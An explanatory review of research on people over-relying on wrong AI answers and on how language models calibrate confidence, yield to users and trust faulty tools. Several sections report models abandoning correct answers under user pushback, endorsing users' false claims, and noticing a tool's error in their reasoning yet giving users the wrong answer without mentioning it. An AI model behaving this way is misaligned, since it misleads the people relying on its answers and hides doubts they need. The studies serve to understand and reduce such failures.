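People can also avoid a mistake by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline any question, and some could also get an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash.

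The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would be wrong. Few people describe such details online, so a model trained mostly on online text is likely to make them up. Step 3.5 Flash got almost every question wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest one, about the car a character drives, but often got the others right. The experiments therefore show how people treat an AI that is nearly always wrong, not how often chatbots err.

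In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% when they could consult it.

The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The fourth and fifth experiments reminded them of this at every question, and the fifth also showed the AI's answer without people having to ask for it. The table gives shares of all six questions.

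| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Third, no money** | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| **Third, money** | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **Fourth, no money** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **Fourth, money** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Fifth, no money** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| **Fifth, money** | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

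People with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some right answers they would have given on their own. They were also far more confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence, people who were not playing for money rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

Money made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its answer less often when they could choose, and they got more questions right. But they still declined far fewer questions than people without the AI.

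With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the fourth experiment, people playing for money without AI were right on about 46% of the questions they attempted, while those with AI were right on about 17%. Over six questions, people without AI lost about 3 cents on average, and people with AI lost about 36 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The threshold may instead have stayed the same, and people may have answered because they overestimated the AI's accuracy. People who had the AI and were playing for money were 74% confident on average, and someone that confident should answer. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations, and the researchers do not choose between them.

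### Whether wrong human advice would do the same

The experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues compare AI advice with no advice. No participants received the same wrong answers from a person, so the results show that a wrong chatbot can mislead people, but not that it misleads them more than a confident friend would.

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. This makes the deference to AI look unusual, but the comparison is weak. The studies behind that finding usually start with people's own estimates, whereas many participants in the film experiments probably had no idea what colour the turtle was in an animated film they had never seen, so they had little reason to hold on to a view of their own.

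Other experiments suggest that whether people trust a machine's advice more than a person's depends on who the person is. People gave forecasts more weight when they thought an algorithm had made them, but people judging simulated X-rays trusted a human expert more than an AI. A chatbot's wrong answer might therefore mislead people less than a film critic's but more than a stranger's. Researchers could test this by giving people the same wrong answers and attributing them to a critic, a stranger or a chatbot.

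Even if people treated all three alike, chatbots could still do more harm because they are more likely to answer when they do not know. Most people would admit they had no idea about the turtle, but Step 3.5 Flash gave an answer, and the participants had no sign that it was a guess.

### Rejecting right answers

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that teams in a quiz tournament under-relied on AI more often than they over-relied on it. Nine teams, with 23 experienced trivia players in total, played 24 matches with help from 16 AI systems. In one part of each match, a team agreed on an answer without help. It then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems, and gave a final answer.

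The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. An AI system picked at random was right 59% of the time, and a team that always chose the better of the two AI answers with hindsight would have scored 78%. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a right one from an AI, and they gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time.

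Both rates are much lower than those in the puzzle experiments. The players were experts and wanted to win, and they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. A quiz answer is also often easier to recognize than to recall, so players could check a suggestion against the clues. They also improved with practice. When the two AI systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end.

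Teams did much worse when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other was right, failing to switch 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be part of the reason, but it is also sensible to keep an answer when the team and one AI agree against the other AI. Their agreement adds little evidence, though, when a question has a tempting wrong answer that attracts both people and AI systems.

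Agreement between the AI systems had a similar effect. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time.

In another part of the match, an AI could answer before anyone saw what it would propose, and teams could mute it if they did not trust it. One AI answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI systems than they would have by leaving them active. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than the best moment in hindsight, often after teams had lost points on wrong answers. Even players who saw every mistake took time to correct their assumptions about an AI.

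### Why people expect a chatbot to be right

People probably expect right answers from chatbots mainly because they have already seen many. The quiz players knew nothing about the AI systems at first, but came to choose them roughly in order of how well they performed. Experience is a less reliable guide to a general-purpose chatbot, because success on one subject may reveal little about another. Someone who gets ten good recipes from a chatbot learns almost nothing about its knowledge of tax law. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the result of generalizing from such successes as an "illusion of universal competence".

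Chatbots' fluency makes this worse. Hesitation and clumsy wording often show that a person is unsure, but a chatbot can write an invented fact as smoothly as a real one. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns that people may take this agreement as a sign that an answer is definitive.

A friendly tone can have a similar effect. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. The chatbot was warm for some participants and neutral for others. Participants could look up answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one.

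Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Warmth did not seem to determine it. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, so neither group focused on the answers most likely to be wrong, where checking would have been most useful.

Checking also takes effort. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer hard factual questions with help from an AI, which linked to its sources on four of the questions. Most participants (189) never clicked a link. People spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they did not.

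Suppose that checking an answer takes a minute and a chatbot is wrong once in 20 answers. A user who checks everything will spend about 20 minutes for each error, and may still not recognize it. Checking is worth that time for the dose of a medicine but not for the name of an actor. A user can therefore take the companies' warning seriously and still have good reason to leave most answers unchecked.

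### Stated trust and behaviour

How much people say they trust AI partly predicts how they use it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who reported more trust opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. But they rated their trust after finishing the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected their ratings.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared trust with behaviour in a fact-checking task. In the study, 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims and chose whether to use each verdict or do more research. The correlation between trust and using the AI's verdicts was 0.43, so trust accounted for about 18% of the differences between people in their use of the verdicts. Those who trusted the AI less relied more on the evidence behind its verdicts. The paper also reports negative correlations between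 trust and use of the AI within each of the sample's three groups. These are hard to reconcile with the positive correlation for the whole sample, so the exact strength of the link is uncertain.

What people say about checking can also differ from what they do. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said that missing links made them suspicious of an answer, yet most participants never opened the links they had. People in the experiment with an unhelpful assistant kept following its advice after rating it unreliable.

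Such gaps may arise partly because survey questions are about chatbots in general, and a sceptical reply has no consequences for the respondent. Someone who needs an answer has to compare the chatbot with the alternatives, which may be a guess or several minutes of searching.

### General warnings and hedged answers

A general warning can make people more cautious. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer about relying on AI, along with two other changes to the AI's advice, on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. With the disclaimer, fewer people moved their estimates all or nearly all of the way to the AI's figure. But effects on one task did not necessarily carry over to the other.

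Making people more cautious doesn't always help, because a general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a warning makes people reject an extra 10% of its answers, right and wrong alike. Out of every 1,000 answers, they would reject 10 more wrong ones and 90 more right ones. The warning would help if it led people to check those answers instead of rejecting them, but they would have to check 100 answers to find 10 errors.

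Hedging individual answers can be more useful than a general warning, because it can identify the doubtful ones. It also has a much larger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses for each phrase, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

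Such a strong reaction helps only if the model hedges on the answers people should doubt. If it hedges on an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, nearly everyone will reject that answer, including people whose own guess would be worse. Nearly everyone will also accept an invented fact if the model sounds certain about it.

People also respond to confidence figures that contain no useful information. Warren and colleagues chose their eight claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low stated certainty. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. The quiz players seldom cited the AI systems' confidence scores as a reason for a decision, and when they did, they were right only 52% of the time. Unless models state their confidence accurately, hedging will shift people's trust without making it more accurate.

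### Sources and explanations

Kim and colleagues asked people questions with two possible answers and showed them an AI's response with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column shows the rate at which people overrode the AI's wrong answers divided by the rate for its right answers.

| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
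| **Nothing** | 67% | 78% | 0.7 |
| **Explanation** | 78% | 83% | 0.8 |
| **Sources** | 73% | 68% | 1.2 |
| **Explanation and sources** | 80% | 77% | 1.1 |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, while sources made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The ratios are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible. Even so, at a ratio of 1.2, overriding the AI improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 55% of the time.

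The links would probably have helped more if more people had clicked them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. People chose whether to click, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The links in this experiment also led to real, relevant sources, which chatbots do not always provide.

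Warren and colleagues made checking easier by putting two evidence documents in the same window as the AI's verdict, one click away. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They used 73% of the right verdicts and only 36% of the wrong ones, a much better result than any in the table. But everyone had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. Also, the alternative to using a verdict was to "do more research", which is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

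The same experiment tested two kinds of explanation. One gave the AI's reasons for its verdict, and the other described which parts of the evidence made the AI more or less certain. A third group saw no real explanation. The researchers had expected the explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used right or wrong verdicts. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing.

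Explanations replaced some of the checking. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all of the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received them. Checking less is a risk if the explanation is misleading. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be clear and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

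An explanation can still expose an error when it contains something people can easily check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one of the AI's answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations like this one, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. This fits five earlier studies, cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

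### Answering first and asking a second AI

Some designs interrupt automatic acceptance of AI advice, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, such designs have reduced over-reliance more consistently than explanations have, at least when people make a single decision. But three of these designs failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They worked especially poorly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

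The quiz teams rarely gave up a right answer, but they all answered before seeing the AI's answer, so it is hard to know how much the order mattered. Answering first is also a disadvantage when the AI is better than the person, because people may defend a wrong answer once they have stated it. In the trial with physicians, answering first did not improve overall scores.

Another way to check a chatbot is to ask a different one. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, while ordinary web searches did not predict accuracy. People chose their own sources, so those who asked a second AI may already have been more skilled. A second AI also helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first AI and the person asking. When one AI agreed with a quiz team's wrong answer, the team usually kept that answer, even when the right one was on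 the screen.

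## How AI models judge their own errors and those of other systems

A chatbot that hedges helps its users only if it hedges on the answers most likely to be wrong. This depends on how well the model can estimate its own chance of error and how much of that estimate it conveys to them. Models now also use search results, calculations and reports from other models, so their answers also depend on how much they rely on each of these sources.

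### From the model's probabilities to the user's estimate

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and treat the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. Users normally see only the text and have to use it to judge how much to believe the answer.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information users miss. They showed 122 people answers from one of three models, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

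| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, multiple choice** | 75% | 59% |
| **PaLM 2, multiple choice** | 75% | 60% |
| **GPT-4o, short answers** | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities contained much information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

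In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. People estimated the model's accuracy better in these cases, and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most had no expertise in the subjects, and when they rejected a model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can check it or ask an expert.

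It is simpler to ask a model how confident it is, but Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence loses much of the information in the model's internal probabilities. Four models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later they saw each answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". On the measure in the table above, internal probabilities scored between 62% and 80%, and stated confidence scored between 51% and 68%. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

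The models' stated confidence predicted whether they would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This could simply be because the models withheld answers whenever their stated confidence was low, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that internal probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted which answers the models would withhold, but predicted correctness little better than chance. In four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated confidence was also more closely tied to whether the model stood by an answer than to whether the answer was right. "90% sure" therefore probably means that the model will stick to its answer, not that nine in ten such answers are right.

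Different measures of a model's confidence can move in opposite directions. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked several measures through the same conversations with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy was rising because the user had supplied the right answer. The probability it gave to the words of its own answer often rose on the same turns. Two products that display this model's confidence could therefore give users opposite impressions if they use different measures.

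### Why training can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can learn them only if they appear in the collection. The share of these facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the share that are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

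The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and developers could encourage that in the second stage, which turns the model into an assistant. But they also want it to score well on public tests, and nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than the model would get for saying "I don't know".

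Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

Answering gains points on average only when p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 90% likely to be right gains an average of 0.6 points by answering. At 75% it gains nothing, and at 60% it loses an average of 0.6.

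Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers only 60 and gets 52 right. The first scores higher on accuracy alone, 60 to 52. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first scores −60 and the second scores 28.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that the tests reward guessing, not how much of models' guessing they cause. Developers can penalize wrong answers in their own training even if the public tests don't. The rule also works only if a model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time will keep answering and lose 0.2 points per question on average.

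In Tran's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B was poor at judging when it was wrong. Given the option to abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions it had twice answered wrongly, but also on 62% of those it had twice answered correctly. It was only about 1.5 times as likely to withhold a wrong answer as a right one. With a one-point penalty for errors, abstaining at those rates raises a model's score only if it would otherwise be right less than about 60% of the time. With a three-point penalty, the limit is about 82%.

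### When someone challenges a right answer

Models can also doubt themselves too much. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told the model about a second, fictitious language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. They said the second model had given the same answer or the opposite one, or they withheld its answer. The first model could see its own original answer in some cases but not in others.

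Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, changed its answer after opposing advice 85% of the time when its original answer was hidden, but only 39% of the time when the answer was visible. Seeing its answer also made the model more confident, although it gained no new information. The effect disappeared when the model was told that the visible answer came from a different model.

Opposing advice had too much influence on Gemma. Suppose a model choosing between two options is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to about 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's initial answer was hidden from it, its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule implies. A fall that large would leave the model in the example only 37% sure, and it would switch. With two options, advice with a stated accuracy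 of 50% is worthless, yet Gemma still usually switched unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

Gemma's response to agreement was about right, at 1.1 times the calculated amount, but even this may have been too much. The calculation treats the two models' errors as independent, but the researchers had told Gemma that the other model was trained on the same data. Two such models probably share many mistakes, so their agreement should count for less, as it should when a radiologist and an AI respond to the same shadow.

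In an ordinary chat, a model can see its earlier answers, so its tendency to stick with them partly offsets its tendency to give criticism too much weight. After receiving opposing advice, Gemma was about nine percentage points overconfident on average when it could see its earlier answer, and 30 points underconfident when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer brought its average confidence much closer to the right level, but two biases that cancel on average can still produce many bad decisions.

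When a user challenges a model's answer, how often the model changes it varies widely between studies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed only 4% to 11% of answers, while asserting something false changed 15% to 34%. The models and tasks differed, so the lower figures do not prove that newer models change their answers less readily.

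Models' tendency to abandon right answers when questioned seems to come largely from the training that turns them into assistants. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after this training. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the earlier versions mostly kept their right answers. The later versions gave up more than half of the right answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. One likely reason is that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer agreement.

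Tran found that telling models they were wrong led them to abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B had repeated 81 wrong answers once. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording, but the models also adopted many wrong answers that the user supplied. People therefore cannot test an answer by objecting to it, because a changed answer may only reflect the objection.

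Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* that how often a model yields to a user depends heavily on how easily it can check the user's claim. They put 200 questions to eight models with reasoning switched off, then had a simulated user push a particular answer three times. Where a right answer existed, the user pushed a wrong one. The table shows how often the models had adopted the user's answer by the end, excluding cases where they agreed from the start.

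| Type of question | Adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| **Easily checked facts** | 1.3% |
| **Logic puzzles where one clue disproves the answer** | 6.4% |
| **Logic puzzles that need at least four clues** | 29.7% |
| **Quantities that nobody can know** | 8.0% |
| **Contested political questions** | 13.1% |
| **Personal choices** | 77.0% |

On the harder puzzles, models gave in to the user 35.5% of the time when they could not reliably solve the puzzle, but only 3.5% of the time when they could. In most of these cases, then, the model seems to have followed a confident user because it had no good answer of its own, rather than abandoned a solution it could reach. Following the user is reasonable in itself, since a confident user is often right. The model's mistake is to endorse the answer instead of reporting that it could not check it.

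With reasoning set to its maximum, neither of the two models tested adopted a wrong answer on any puzzle. Claude Sonnet 5 solved all the harder puzzles it completed, up from 70%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98%, up from 24%. More reasoning helped less with personal choices, where there was nothing to check. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's preference less often than before, but GPT-5.6 Luna still did so about 90% of the time.

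### Advice from people and algorithms

People's preference for human or algorithmic advice depends on the task and on what they have seen. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested whether language models have such preferences. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the human experts higher, by an average of 5 to 31 points out of 100.

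In a second test, based on Dietvorst's forecasting experiments, the models instead favored algorithms over human experts. Each model saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, then bet $100 on which would get the next prediction right. One of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Each was the better forecaster in half the trials, so a good judge would have chosen each equally often. On predictions of student performance, the models chose the algorithm 70% of the time. When the human was better, the smaller model in each family still bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time.

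The labels seem to have caused this, because the models had no consistent preference when both forecasters were algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues found the opposite preference in people.

Both patterns had changed by January 2026, when Bo and colleagues repeated the tests with models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. Average trust ratings for humans and algorithms were now about equal, though the models rated the algorithm higher more often than the human. The newer models were also much better at picking the more accurate forecaster. The researchers' statistical model implies that when the human was better, the smaller new models bet on the algorithm only about 7% of the time. They still leaned slightly towards algorithms, but this could be due to chance. Findings about the preferences of one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

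### Tools that return wrong results

Models seldom see such a clear record of another system's errors. They usually receive a single search result or calculation and must decide whether to believe it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes into such results and gave them to 14 models. The models used web search for factual questions, a second language model for document summaries, and a program that ran code for arithmetic. The last column covers only questions that a model could answer correctly without the tool.

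| Tool | Adopted the error | Adopted the error despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Web search** | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| **Summaries by another model** | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| **Running code** | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Most of these errors were plausible, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. But when the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, models still repeated it 12.6% of the time. In a smaller check, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted plausible search errors about half the time.

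Trusting a tool over one's own answer is often sensible. Suppose a model does a type of sum correctly 90% of the time, and a calculator is right 99.9% of the time. When they disagree and one of them is right, the calculator is the right one about 99% of the time. If the calculator were right only 80% of the time, the model would be the right one 69% of the time. The models in the experiment had no information showing that the tool was always wrong, and a model that had learned from ordinary calculators would reasonably defer, so the high rates of deference do not by themselves show bad judgement.

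What the models did after noticing a problem is harder to excuse. Some questioned a result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, but then gave the user the wrong one and rarely mentioned the conflict. Models also gave too much weight to the source of a result, and were much more likely to accept a wrong calculation from a tool than the same figures from the user. A rough estimate should easily catch a very large arithmetic error, yet models adopted answers that were wrong by a factor of two or more about a quarter of the time.

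Errors can also build up when a model uses several tools. In tasks where a model had to find a fact and then use it in a calculation, accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned correct results and between 20% and 26% when both returned wrong ones. Models also adopted false claims 94.7% of the time when they relied on a second model's report to answer questions about long documents. They had much less to check the report against than a person who can open the original.

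The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models are better at resisting errors. Yang, Song and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) examines models that could consult a specialized program for classifying items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations. Stronger models followed the program's output more completely, even though they were better at finding good alternatives themselves. Greater knowledge may help a model spot a false fact, but not a mistaken prediction that looks like the tool's other outputs.

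A model can also misjudge what a tool has checked. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash used a tool that did not test whether a set of movements was physically possible, but took the tool's approval as proof that the times were consistent. In another case, the instructions required a check with a tool that the researchers had removed. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out that the tool was missing and offered the user three options, and GPT-5.5 also reported the problem. These individual examples do not show how often either behaviour occurs.

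Among the remedies that Yang, Song and colleagues tested, instructions to verify results gave the best balance, reducing the adoption of errors with all three tools with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct. Labelling search results as low-reliability also helped, but less, and such labels are useful only if someone knows which results are unreliable.

### Developers' rules and the cost of hedging

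Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to take responsibility for its mistakes without excessive anxiety. Under the constitution, Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. This is close to the reasoning in the calculator example.

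OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, is more explicit about trade-offs. The 2025 versions advise models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. They also rank the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking does not show how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, and a model's best policy depends on those differences. In an invented example, a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.5, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. The model should then decline to answer if its chance of being right is below 67%, hedge between 67% and 80%, and answer plainly above 80%. If a confident wrong answer were worth −10 instead, as it might be for a question about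 a drug dose, the model should hedge between 67% and about 95%.

If a model hedged every answer or none, its wording would not show users which answers to doubt, and they would have to find the errors themselves. The case for having models admit more doubt is therefore strongest where their internal probabilities can be used to identify likely errors but their wording cannot, as in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

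Telling a model to be more careful may reduce some errors but increase others. *FIGS* (2026) reports a test of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a user wanted agreement or sympathy. An instruction to put accuracy first made every model less likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. But seven also became more likely to be cold or paternalistic towards users who deserved support, and about half of these new failures were severe. Like general warnings to people, the instruction changed the models' overall behaviour without making them much better at distinguishing users who deserved support from those they shouldn't have agreed with.

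Models could give more useful warnings when they have found a specific reason for doubt. If a search result contradicts the answer a model would otherwise have given, the model can report both answers and their sources, so the user knows what to check. In experiments by Yang, Song and colleagues, models that noticed such conflicts usually did not mention them.
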